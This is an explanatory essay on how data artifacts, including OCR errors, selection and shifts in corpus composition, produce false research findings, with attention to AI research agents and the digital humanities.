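# Validating AI-generated research findings that may rest on data artifacts

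## What is a data artifact, and why do ordinary statistical tests miss it?

A data artifact is a real pattern in a dataset that comes from how people or machines made or processed the data, not from the thing under study. Laboratory scientists use the word in the same sense. *Artifacts* (2026), an entry in the US National Library of Medicine's subject headings, includes among its examples structures that tissue processing leaves on a microscope slide. Scholars who use computers to study literature and history have argued over the problem for about two decades, and it has become more pressing now that AI systems search datasets and write up findings largely by themselves.

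One well-documented artifact was found in software for reading chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia. They had 158,323 images from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network at Indiana University. They scored each neural network by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A neural network trained on the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

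Much of the higher score reflected which hospital an image came from rather than the condition of the lungs. The labels put pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so knowing the hospital made the diagnosis much easier to predict. A rule that ranked images by hospital alone scored 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from either place. One clue was a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the picture, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital without it.

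Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varying only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a 5% rate, the network scored about the same on new patients from those hospitals (0.739) as on patients in Indiana (0.732). When Mount Sinai had a 9.9% rate and the NIH 0.1%, the network's score rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they rest on only 39 images with pneumonia, but the rise at the original hospitals is hard to explain unless the network was using a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia.

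All the home scores came from patients the researchers had kept out of training, which is the standard safeguard in machine learning. It did not expose the problem here because those patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, and their images contained the same clues.

### From the event to the claim

An artifact can enter at any step between an event and a published claim about it. The event happens, and a record of it survives. Someone digitises the record, which includes choosing what to scan, and turns the result into variables such as a date or a diagnosis. An analysis finds a pattern in the variables, and someone interprets the pattern as a statement about what happened.

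Selection can introduce artifacts at the start of the chain, because some events leave records and others do not. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Libraries also choose which books to collect. In one large digital library, women's share of English-language fiction titles fell from around 50% in the late nineteenth century to roughly 20% by 1970. The blog post *Romance and Quantitative Literary Studies* (2023) quotes the literary historian Katherine Bode, who raises the possibility that the fall reflects what elite university and public libraries collected.

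Digitisation adds marks from the equipment and software used. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used scanners from different makers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed. A network could tell the two departments apart every time, and their pneumonia rates differed (41.1% and 32.8%), so a study inside a single hospital would have had the same problem. The researchers noticed the reversed images only when they looked through the scans by hand. Text collections similarly contain words misread by optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns an image of a page into text.

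Artifacts can also come from how variables are coded. Mount Sinai's labelling software counted an image as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The other two sites applied a stricter rule, so part of the 34.2% may result from this difference. *OpenScientist* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in early runs of an AI research agent on Alzheimer's disease data. The agent read empty spreadsheet cells as zeros, so people with no brain scan on file for amyloid, a protein that builds up in the disease, were counted as having a negative scan. It also treated duplicate records as independent observations.

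An analysis setting that does not suit the data can create a pattern that is not in the data. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for AI agents, includes such a trap, built around a chemical mark that covers long stretches of the genome. By default, the software detects narrow peaks. It runs without an error message and returns a complete-looking result, but it cuts the long stretches into fragments and underestimates how much of the genome carries the mark.

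At the last link, the pattern may be stable but wrongly named. Zech and colleagues warn that a classifier for collapsed lungs may learn to detect the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat them. It might do well in any hospital where doctors follow this practice, yet miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis. Methodologists would say that its score lacks construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the intended concept.

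An error at one step can also carry into the next. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that overlooks stray RNA in a cell sample, mistakes the resulting gene signal for a marker of one group of cells, and then proposes that gene as a driver of those cells' behavior.

### Noise, coding errors and fabrication

Random noise is the chance variation in any sample. A pattern that comes from noise usually disappears when someone collects new data, because chance variation rarely repeats in the same direction. An artifact tends to reappear because the process that produced it also shapes the new data.

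A coding error makes a program do something the analyst did not intend. The error recurs whenever the same program runs, but a second analyst who writes fresh code for the same data will probably not repeat it. An artifact in the data remains even when the code is rewritten. The distinction is less clear in data preparation. Blank cells that turn into zeros are a programming error to someone who reads the code, but an artifact to someone who receives only the finished table. Fabrication is easier to distinguish because a made-up result has no data behind it and re-running the analysis will not produce it.

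A successful re-run is therefore weak evidence against an artifact, which matters when interpreting the test scores of AI research agents. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports by the agent of that name. The scientists could reproduce 85.5% of the statements that rested on data analysis, but found only 57.9% of the interpretive statements accurate. The 85.5% figure is evidence against coding errors and fabrication, but almost no evidence against artifacts, because a scientist who re-analyses the same dataset will meet the same artifact.

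New data are a better check if they come from a different process, but they can still miss an artifact. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on confounds, which are third factors that vary with both the images and the diagnosis. They also found that testing a network on outside data was not enough to show that it relied on signs of disease, since the outside data may contain the same confounds.

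### Why a larger sample does not help

An estimate is the sum of three parts:

estimate = true effect + bias + sampling error

Bias is the systematic part of the error, and an artifact is bias that someone has mistaken for an effect. Sampling error depends on which records happened to be sampled. Its typical size, the standard error, shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so collecting a hundred times as many records cuts it to a tenth but leaves the bias unchanged.

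Researchers who monitor the safety of medical products make the same point in terms of variance. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* uses a model in which, if the true effect is zero, the estimate varies around the average bias with variance σ² + s², where σ² is the spread of the bias from one question to another and s² is the sampling variance. Adding records moves s² towards zero but does not reduce σ².

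A small example gives a sense of the sizes. Take two groups of records in which 5% truly have some feature, so that the true difference is zero. Suppose the labelling rule is slightly looser for one group and wrongly marks an extra 5 records in every 1,000. The measured rates are then 5.5% and 5%, a bias of 0.5 percentage points. The usual test divides the difference by its standard error, with n records in each group:

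z = (0.055 − 0.050) / √[(0.055 × 0.945 + 0.050 × 0.950) / n]

By convention a difference is statistically significant when z lies beyond 1.96 in either direction. On average the test gives these results:

| Records in each group | Standard error (percentage points) | z | 95% confidence interval for the difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 1.6 | −0.12 to 1.12 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
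| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 16 | 0.44 to 0.56 |

With 10,000 records in each group, the artifact can't be distinguished from noise. It reaches statistical significance at about 15,300 per group. With a million per group, the P value has more than fifty zeros after the decimal point, and the narrow confidence interval excludes the correct answer, zero.

The test's arithmetic is correct. A P value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation is true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) points out that those assumptions cover how researchers collected the data, analysed them and chose which results to present. A very small P value indicates that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. In the example, the hypothesis of no difference is true, and the false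 assumption is that both groups had the same labelling rule. Many people read more into a P value than this. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

How much can a small bias cost? Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact identity for the error of a sample average:

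error = ρ × √[(1 − f) / f] × σ

In this formula σ is the spread of the values in the population (not the spread of the bias, as above), f is the fraction of the population in the dataset, and ρ is the correlation between a person's value and whether that person is in the dataset. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero, but self-selection does not. For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for people's reports that they would vote for Donald Trump. A simple random sample of n people has a squared error of roughly σ²/n. If 1% of eligible voters respond, setting that equal to the square of Meng's formula gives n = f / [(1 − f)ρ²] = 0.0101 / 0.000025, so the responses of some 2.3 million people have about the same squared error as a random sample of 400. The formula covers only selection bias. It assumes the recorded values are correct, so wrong labels or misread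 words add further error.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with the official count of first doses. The largest survey recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week. By May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high, with a margin of error too small to see on a graph. A smaller survey used a panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, and the official figure fell within its margin of error in 10 of 11 waves. Part of the Facebook survey's error arose because people with a high-school education or less, who were less likely to be vaccinated, made up 39% of American adults but 21% of the sample, even after weighting.

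The survey also exaggerated the rise, because its error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. A constant error would have cancelled out of the trend. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a similar contrast in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was off by 37% on average and one with 2,700 by 14%.

### AI research agents and the digital humanities

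An AI research agent is a system built on a language model that plans analyses, runs code and writes up results with little human direction. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such agents by whether the system or a person picks the next step. A user of OpenScientist types in a question and can attach a dataset. The agent then works through ten rounds by default. In each round it reviews its earlier findings, writes and runs new analyses, searches the medical literature and saves what it has found. It then turns the saved findings into a report. Kosmos can run for 12 hours, and in an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers, according to Mitchener and colleagues. Newer systems, such as the pipeline in *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026), do everything from drafting the task to writing the report. In Ha's pipeline, coding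 agents also check their own work at each stage. The volume is already large. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks. Such agents usually start from a dataset that someone else has already made, and a later section covers how they fail at that point.

The digital humanities, which use computers to study literature, history and culture, ran into artifacts early because of the material they study. *Slow data public health* distinguishes "designed" data, which researchers gather to describe a population, from "organic" data, the by-product of some other activity. A digitised library is organic data. HathiTrust, a digital library of more than 17 million volumes, holds what major research libraries had acquired for their readers, and nobody selected it as a sample of everything in print. There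 was an official count of vaccine doses to compare data with, but there is usually none for a digitised library, so the size of the bias is hard to establish.

The methods came from other fields, including text recognition and topic models (which group words that tend to occur in the same documents) from computer science. Significance tests assume random sampling or random assignment, but a library's collection involves neither. In 2017 Bode published an article criticizing large-scale text analysis for neglecting book history, the study of how books came to be published, sold and kept. Post45's *Katherine Bode, A World of Fiction* describes the fierce public argument that followed over what a corpus (the texts a study analyses) can represent.

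## Can text-recognition errors create a false trend?

Most digital collections of old books and newspapers hold page images and the text that OCR software has extracted from them. Studies that count words use the text. If the software recognises a larger share of the words in newer publications than in older ones, a word can appear to become more common even though its use has not changed.

OCR works in stages. The software first cleans up the image, for example by straightening the lines and raising the contrast. It then divides the page into columns, blocks and lines, and matches the shapes in each line to letters. Many programs also use a word list or a statistical model of the language to favour likely words. To measure the errors, researchers compare the output with a transcription that a person has typed or corrected:

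character error rate = (wrong + missing + extra characters) / characters in the correct text

The word error rate is the same calculation for whole words. It is usually higher, because one wrong letter spoils a word.

### Why the errors are not random

Until about 1800, English printers used a long form of the letter s (ſ) at the start and in the middle of words. It looks almost like an f, and text-recognition (OCR) software that hasn't been trained on it reads "west" as "weft". Hill and Hengchen (2019), in *Quantifying the impact of dirty OCR on historical text analysis*, compared OCR and hand-typed versions of 2,231 eighteenth-century documents. The letter s was the only one that made a word less likely to be recognized correctly. With very common words such as "the" removed, "fame" was among the twenty most frequent words in the OCR version but was not in the top 500 of the typed version.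 Most of the extra cases were presumably misreadings of "same".

Paper, printing and microfilm also affect accuracy. For *Mining for the Meanings of a Murder*, Strange, Wodak and Wood (2014) collected newspaper coverage of an 1873 murder trial in New York, much of it from microfilm. Some pages were smudged or badly exposed, and on others ink showed through from the back. Accuracy was 94.5% for articles from the *New York Times* but 65% for those from the *Albany Argus*.

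Page layout causes a different kind of error. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 ways of extracting text from Spanish scholarship on the Visigoths. One tool, which copies the text stored inside a PDF, got 97.5% of characters right in files made on a computer but 57.3% in documents with several columns, where it put the text in the wrong order.

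### From recognition rate to trend

Suppose writers use a word 100 times per million words throughout a century. The software recognises it 60% of the time in early scans and 90% of the time in later ones. Leaving aside other words misread as this one, the count is:

measured rate = true rate × share recognised

Suppose a word's true rate stays at 100 per million, but the software reads it correctly 60% of the time in early scans and 90% of the time in later ones. The measured rate then rises by half, from 60 to 90 per million. Dividing by the total number of words does not correct this, because garbled words still count towards the total. With ten million words from each period, the counts would be 600 and 900, a difference of almost eight standard errors, so a significance test would strongly support a rise that never happened. The same change in recognition could also hide a real decline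 by making a fall from 100 to 67 per million look flat.

The long s could produce such a jump. If the software cannot recognize it, a count of "west" will rise around 1800, when printers stopped using the letter, but a count of "north", which has no s, will not. Hill and Hengchen found no link between publication date and accuracy in their own collection. This is unsurprising, since printers used the long s for nearly all of the period the collection covers, so the letter could have caused little change in accuracy over time.

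In *Temporal Bias in Historical Newspaper Digitisation*, Toch, Ifrah and Birnhack (2026) measured this kind of drift using trademark notices that the British administration in Palestine published between 1922 and 1948. Their software used OCR to identify each notice and match its picture to the right record, and they checked its results against an existing hand-made database of 7,263 trademarks. The success rate rose by 0.38 percentage points a year, from about 80% in 1922 to 89% in 1946. If the number of applications had been constant, a count of the matched ones would still have grown by about 11% over that period.

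The gazette moved the pictures from above the notices to below them in May 1928, but the success rate did not jump then. Toch and colleagues therefore attribute the drift to the condition of the paper and the quality of the scans. They inferred this by elimination and did not measure the paper's condition separately.

Recognition accuracy does not always improve over time, and it can change differently for different words. *Who Advertises in Newspapers?* (Venglarova, Adam and colleagues, 2024) examined the errors that processing steps added in a study of job advertisements from 29 Austrian newspapers, published between 1850 and 1950. In a test, the program that selected relevant pages found 89% of them. OCR then misread 12.2% of characters and 30.6% of words. The paper left the errors from cutting pages into separate advertisements to a later publication.

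For 2,779 advertisements, they had both the raw OCR text and a corrected transcription. They counted five occupations in each version, before and after the end of 1900. Dividing their counts by the number of advertisements in each period (1,016 and 1,763) gives the change in each occupation's share:

| Occupation | Mentions in raw text, early → late | Mentions in corrected text, early → late | Change in share, raw text | Change in share, corrected text |
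|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperhanger | 2 → 4 | 6 → 10 | × 1.15 | × 0.96 |
| Maid | 5 → 25 | 7 → 28 | × 2.9 | × 2.3 |
| Shop assistant (female) | 7 → 14 | 8 → 21 | × 1.15 | × 1.5 |
| Baker | 4 → 22 | 4 → 37 | × 3.2 | × 5.3 |
| Agent or representative | 6 → 18 | 10 → 21 | × 1.7 | × 1.2 |

The raw text overstates the growth in advertisements for agents and understates it for bakers. It contains all four early mentions of bakers but only 22 of the 37 later ones. The counts are too small to establish how the Austrian labour market changed, but sampling error cannot explain the differences between the two versions of the text, because both come from the same advertisements.

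### Which results survive noisy text?

Many large-scale results hold up well despite text-recognition (OCR) errors. Hill and Hengchen found that every topic in a topic model of the typed books also appeared in a model of the OCR version. They also tested software that identifies a text's author from word and letter frequencies, using samples it had attributed correctly from the typed version. It named the right author for 92% to 94% of the OCR versions once page accuracy reached about 75%, and cleaner text added little. Their accuracy score combines the share of OCR words that are correct with the share of the original words that the OCR captured. Topic models and author identification both pool evidence from thousands of words, so scattered errors weaken the signal without pointing consistently to another topic or author.

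Strange and colleagues also concluded that correcting errors was desirable but not essential. They wanted to know whether opinion of the killer, who had shot his father, changed after the court heard the father's threatening letters. They tested which words became significantly more or less common in three versions of the coverage. The first was the raw OCR text, in which about 82% of words appeared in a dictionary. The second included only the editorials and letters to the editor from that raw text. The third was a hand-corrected copy of the second, in which about 98% of words appeared in a dictionary. They used this version as the standard.

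The raw text produced 2,852 significant words, of which only 12% were also significant in the standard version. Restricting the raw text to opinion pieces, without correcting the spelling, raised that share to 48%. Reports of court proceedings dominated the later coverage, so the unrestricted comparison partly measured a change in genre.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of OCR errors, because the hand correction also removed duplicate and irrelevant passages. The standard also contained only opinion pieces, which favoured the restricted version. Even so, about half the significant words in the restricted raw text were false positives by that standard. One was "maudlin", which appeared in the raw text three times before the letters and never afterwards. The software had misread a later occurrence as "inaudlin". Correcting that error changed the counts to three and one, and the difference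 was no longer significant.

Text-recognition errors distort results much more when those results depend on particular words. Hill and Hengchen compared OCR text with a typed version, looking in each for pairs of words that occur together more often than chance predicts. On pages with 60% to 65% accuracy, mismatches between the two versions amounted to 54% of the pairs in the typed version. They fell below 4% only on pages with more than 95% accuracy. Pairs missing from the OCR text included "public nuisance" and "public institutions", which a historian of the period might want to study.

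Van Strien, Beelen and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of OCR Quality on Downstream NLP Tasks*, compared raw and corrected versions of about 30,000 newspaper articles, grouped by OCR quality. A single wrong character could make software split one sentence into two. Software that labels grammatical links between words did especially badly when the words were far apart. Its accuracy on links spanning more than five words was 57% in the articles with the best OCR and 9% in those with the worst. OCR errors affected place names more than personal names.

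They were also less optimistic than Hill and Hengchen about topic models. They matched each topic from the raw text to its nearest equivalent from the corrected text, then checked whether articles stayed in the equivalent topic. On average, 42% did in the best group and 20% in the worst. OCR errors may not explain all of this movement, since topic models can vary from one run to the next and the worst group was much smaller. The two findings are compatible because Hill and Hengchen mainly compared each topic's leading words, which can look right even when many documents move to a different topic.

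The usual quality scores may not reveal the problem. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Embedding-Based Topic Models to OCR Noise*, Zosa, Mutuvi and colleagues (2021) added artificial errors to 50,000 news articles and scored the resulting topics for coherence, a measure of how well a topic's leading words fit together. Coherence fell steadily in a standard topic model, although the topics most useful for sorting articles into categories mostly survived. In another kind of model, coherence rose as the text got worse, probably because the model grouped misspelled words together.

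Noisy text is therefore usually adequate for finding broad topics, sorting documents into large categories and identifying who wrote long samples. It is a poor basis for finding the first use of a word, comparing rare words, or studying grammar and word pairs. Counting a word over time pools a lot of text, but this removes only errors that average out. Van Strien and colleagues warn that a change in search results over time may reflect OCR quality rather than usage. They recommend topic modelling only on text with at least 80% accuracy, and ideally above 90%. Text that always meets the 80% threshold can still produce a false trend if its accuracy rises from 82% to 95% over the period.

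### Historians knew about the bias but could not measure it

For *Impact Analysis of OCR Quality on Research Tasks in Digital Archives*, Traub, van Ossenbruggen and Hardman interviewed four historians who had worked with digital newspaper archives or written about digital methods. The historians knew that OCR errors might bias their results, but they could not estimate the bias or say what information they would need to do so. One pointed out that illegal newspapers from the Second World War were printed less clearly than legal ones and so probably had more OCR errors. Another had published word counts from an archive but no longer trusted such counts enough to publish them. The researchers had planned to ask about new analysis tools, but they stopped after four interviews because the historians' distrust of the text made the question pointless.

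Traub and colleagues then tried to find the first mention of Amsterdam in the Dutch national library's newspaper archive. A plain search found a newspaper from 1642. Searching for "Amfterdam", with the long s misread as an f, found one from 1624. They tried 23 more misspellings based on common OCR errors and found nothing earlier. Few older pages remained, so they read them by eye. One from 1619 mentioned the city in a sentence that was missing from the OCR text. The earliest, from June 1618, had the name as "Amfterftam".

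The archive's records were little help. The library had never formally measured its error rates. The OCR software gave each word a confidence score, but the scores depended partly on word lists that had changed during the project, and nobody could establish which list had been used for which pages. The software had also discarded its alternative readings of letters, which might have helped to find missed words.

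### What changes when language models transcribe the page?

Language models that accept images can transcribe a page directly, often with far fewer errors than conventional OCR. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (Levchenko, 2025) tested 12 of them on 1,029 pages from eighteenth-century Russian books. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a character error rate of 3.4%. Tesseract, a widely used conventional program, had a rate of 21.6% on a sample of 100 pages. Newer models have since replaced those in the test, so error rates may now be lower.

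The remaining errors can be harder to notice. Several models inserted letters that Peter the Great's reforms had removed from this kind of printing decades earlier. GPT-4o did so in 59% of the files. Levchenko suggests that the models had learned from Russian texts of many periods without clear dates, and so treated archaic letters as a general sign of old writing. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen et al., 2026) also describes the opposite error, in which models modernise old spellings. In a study of when spelling changed, added archaic letters could make old forms seem to last longer than they did, while modernised spellings could make them seem to disappear too early.

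These errors arise because a model combines what is visible on the page with what it has learned about language. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, warns that this can become a liability when the image is badly degraded. Conventional OCR often produces non-words such as "inaudlin", which a dictionary check can catch. A plausible wrong word passes that check, and a person or an AI research agent with only the text can't check it against the image. Two transcriptions with the same error rate can therefore differ greatly in how easy their errors are to find.

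Another approach is to have a language model correct existing OCR text, but this can make the text worse. In Levchenko's tests, correction without the page image consistently lowered accuracy. With the image, the models in effect transcribed the page again and did no better than without the OCR text. Gómez Rey and colleagues added a correcting model to five extraction methods, and overall accuracy fell in all five. For the method using Tesseract, the share of correct characters fell from 89.1% to 78.8%. The model sometimes changed Latin into Spanish, replacing *possessores* (owners) with *poseedores*. They tested only one fairly small model, and a larger one might do better. But Levchenko also cites an experiment on English manuscripts in which correction by a language model reduced the character error rate from about 5–7% to 1.8%.

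The quality of the original OCR may explain some of the disagreement. Venglarova and colleagues trained a correction model on very poor text, and it greatly improved text of that kind. When they applied it to their own text, which was better, it sometimes introduced new errors. In one advertisement, it changed a misspelled word for women who ironed clothes (*Büglerinnen*) to the correctly spelled word for women painters (*Malerinnen*). If correction improves the text from years with the worst OCR but adds errors to the text from years with the best, it can alter a trend even when the average error rate falls.

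## Can the make-up of a collection create a false trend?

Even a perfect transcription can produce a false trend if the kinds of text in a collection change over time. Suppose a word occurs 10 times per million words in science books and 100 times per million in fiction, and that neither rate ever changes. The rate for the whole corpus is an average of the two, weighted by how much of the text each genre supplies:

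overall rate = (science share × science rate) + (fiction share × fiction rate)

If a word appears 10 times per million words in scientific writing and 100 times per million in fiction, its overall rate depends on the mix of the two. When fiction makes up 20% of the corpus and scientific writing the rest, the overall rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 per million. When fiction grows to 40%, the rate rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46 per million. The word seems to have become 64% more common, although novelists and scientists use it as often as before.

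A shift in the mix can also hide a real decline. If writers in both genres came to use the word 30% less, its rates would fall to 7 and 70 per million, but the overall rate would still rise from 28 to 32. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. In the original example, the distortion equals the change in fiction's share times the gap between the two rates, or 0.2 × 90 = 18 per million. The distortion is therefore fairly small for words that all genres use about equally, but it can be large for words typical of one genre.

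Whether the rise is an artifact depends on the claim. If publishers did start printing more fiction, 46 per million accurately describes what they printed, but it would still be wrong to conclude that writers had come to favour the word. If publishers' output stayed the same and only the choice of books to scan changed, the rise is not evidence of any change in the past.

### How texts get into a digital collection

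The texts available to scan for a digital collection depend first on what survived and what libraries bought. Whoever pays for the scanning then chooses among them. Copyright law limits what they can release, and a company that sells access has a reason to prefer texts its customers will pay to read.

The British Newspaper Archive, which grew out of partnerships between the British Library and private companies, went through all of these filters. Its collection of about 150 billion words covers less than 20% of the library's newspapers. Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whose news?* that such partnerships can let companies choose what to digitise, by criteria that users never see.

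According to *Exploring the Possibility of Peak Individualism*, Google started digitising the collections of more than 40 university libraries for Google Books in 2004, and some 30,000 publishers also sent in books. From the first 15 million books, Google selected about 5 million with good OCR and reliable publication dates. It then released a table of how often each n-gram, a word or short phrase of n words, appeared in each year.

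For copyright reasons, the public tables do not identify the books. A person or AI research agent who downloads the tables can see that a phrase became more common in 1995, but not which books it came from or what else changed in the collection that year.

### Scientific writing in Google Books

Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, looked for changes in the mix of texts using word counts alone. One clue was that "Figure" overtook "figure" in the English data during the 1960s. Scientific texts capitalise the word when they refer to a numbered chart, whereas most other writing does not.

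They then compared whole decades using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two periods use every word at the same rate and 1 when they have no words in common. They could split the total into a contribution from each word and so list the words that changed most. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the top two items were the opening and closing parentheses. Years also ranked high, along with "data", "model" and "percent", and "et al" became more common. This is the vocabulary of academic citation, and it suggests that scientific writing took up a growing part of the corpus during the twentieth century.

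The evidence is indirect, since Pechenick and colleagues had no list of titles to check. Google says it left serials out of the data, so it is unclear how so much text resembling journal articles got in. But a rise in parentheses, years and "et al" together is hard to explain any other way.

The finding undermined a well-known claim that society was forgetting the past more quickly. *Quantitative Analysis of Culture Using Millions of Digitized Books*, the 2011 paper that introduced the corpus, based this claim on mentions of individual years. Mentions of a year such as 1950 peak soon after that year and then fade, and they fade faster for more recent years. The peaks also grew taller over time. Pechenick and colleagues found no such growth in a later set of fiction books and concluded that citations were the likely cause. Fields that publish a lot tend to cite older papers less, so the faster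 fading may reflect scientists' citation habits rather than how quickly society forgets.

Google's first set of English fiction, released in 2009, contained a lot of medical writing despite its label. "Patients" was among the words whose use rose most between the 1950s and the 1980s. The 2012 version was much smaller and seemed free of the problem.

The 2012 fiction set still counted each book once, however many people read it, because it copied library collections. A prolific author can therefore create a trend without having many readers. Upton Sinclair published 11 novels about a character called Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953, so "Lanny" appears more often than "Hitler" in the fiction set for most of the Second World War.

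Some results from Google Books do not depend on the share of scientific writing in the corpus. *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (2018) studied how one form of a word replaces another. In the American data, 71% of the 946 replacements happened before 1900, when the corpus contained less scientific writing, and the later ones followed the same pattern. Spanish also showed the same pattern where the two languages could be compared. Comparing the earlier and later periods is a good defence because the suspected artifact should be weak in the first and strong in the second.

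### A surge of depressive language?

*Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades* (Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues, July 2021) reported that phrases associated with depression had become much more common in books. Cognitive distortions are habits of thought typical of depression and anxiety, such as expecting disaster or judging oneself in absolute terms. A panel of specialists in cognitive behavioural therapy had listed 241 short English phrases as markers of these distortions, including "I am a", "everyone thinks" and "will be". Earlier work had found the phrases more often in the writing of people with depression than in a random sample. The team translated the list into Spanish and German and counted the phrases in the third version of the Google data, which runs to 2019.

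The researchers divided each phrase's yearly count by the estimated number of sentences published that year, which they got by counting full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. To compare rare and common phrases, they then expressed each result as the number of standard deviations from that phrase's average for 1895 to 2019. The median for American books fell for most of the twentieth century, reached its lowest point in 1978 and then climbed. By the end of the period it was almost two standard deviations above nearly all levels since 1900. Spanish books showed a similar climb from 1984, and German books showed a sudden jump in 2007.

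Bollen and colleagues knew about the work on scientific writing and argued that it strengthened their result. Technical books contain few personal phrases, so growth in technical writing should have lowered the counts, but the counts rose. This argument applies only to the recent rise. A growing share of scientific writing would produce a fall like the long one before 1978. The argument also assumes that this share kept growing in the third version of the data, which Pechenick and colleagues had not studied.

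The historian Benjamin Schmidt objected on Twitter within days. Schmidt wrote that the new version seemed to be "basically undocumented", in a post that Benzon (2021) quoted on a blog. Broadstreet's *Friends Don’t Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021) summarises the rest of the argument. Google had scanned the older books in libraries, but the newer ones came through agreements with publishers, and around 2000 the mix changed sharply, with much more fiction. The archaic words "thou", "thee" and "thy" all jumped around 2016, probably because publishers were selling reprints of old books. "Toes", "hair" and phrases about personal experience are much more common in novels than in legal treatises.

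Schmidt then made the case formally with two language researchers in *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions* (Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald, 2021). They argued that the growth of fiction explained the result, and showed that words used more in fiction tended to rise more. They also compared the depressive phrases with their individual words and found that the two moved together.

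In their *Reply to Schmidt et al.*, Bollen and colleagues dismissed the comparison with individual words, since nobody can write "completely bad" without writing "completely" and "bad". That is true, but it does little to answer the comparison, because words such as "I", "am" and "a" also appear in many sentences that have nothing to do with distorted thinking. Their other arguments rely on a null model, an estimate of how much the growth of fiction could have contributed, and a repeat of the analysis without fiction.

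A null model shows what the data would look like if the supposed effect did not exist. To build one for the original paper, Bollen and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of 241 random phrases, with the same mix of lengths as the real list, and tracked them through the same books. The depressive phrases rose well above the range of the random sets. The reply argued that this comparison already controlled for changes in the make-up of the corpus.

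Comparing with random phrases controls for anything that affects all phrases alike, such as an error in estimating the number of sentences, but not for a change that raises some phrases and lowers others. In the example above, a word rose from 28 to 46 per million when fiction grew from 20% to 40% of the collection. A word with the opposite pattern, used 100 times per million in science and 10 times in fiction, would fall from 82 to 64. The average of the two words is 55 both before and after the change. A random set that mixes both kinds of word can therefore stay flat while a list of words typical of fiction rises steeply. A fairer comparison would use random phrases that are as typical of fiction as the depressive ones.

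Bollen and colleagues calculated that their phrases were about 43% more common in fiction than in English books overall. They estimated that the growth of fiction from 1980 to 2019 would have raised the phrases' frequency by only 16%, much less than the rise they had observed. This is the right kind of calculation. It also shows that if nothing else changed, even a corpus that turned entirely into fiction would show a rise of no more than about 43%.

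The reply gives the effect of fiction as a percentage, while the published surge is in standard deviations, so the two cannot be compared directly. A rise of 16% would be two standard deviations, close to the reported excess over earlier levels, if a phrase's rate typically varied by 8% around its average, but only about half a standard deviation if it varied by 30%. Readers cannot tell which is nearer the truth without the observed rise as a percentage. If the 43% is based on total occurrences, it is also dominated by very common phrases such as "will be", whereas the published trend gives every phrase equal weight.

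Bollen and colleagues also subtracted the counts in Google's English fiction set from the counts for all English books and reran the analysis. The curve hardly changed. This is their best evidence because it removes the suspected cause directly. If novels had produced the whole surge, it should have disappeared.

However, the test depends on how accurately books are labelled. Google defines its fiction set as books that a library or publisher identified as fiction, so an unlabelled novel stays in the remainder. If unlabelled novels became more common as Google took more books from publishers, the remainder would drift towards fiction as well. The mix of non-fiction may also have changed, and removing fiction would not correct for that. A switch from library shelves to publishers' catalogues could have brought in more memoirs, self-help books and popular histories, which contain more personal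 phrases than academic monographs or government reports.

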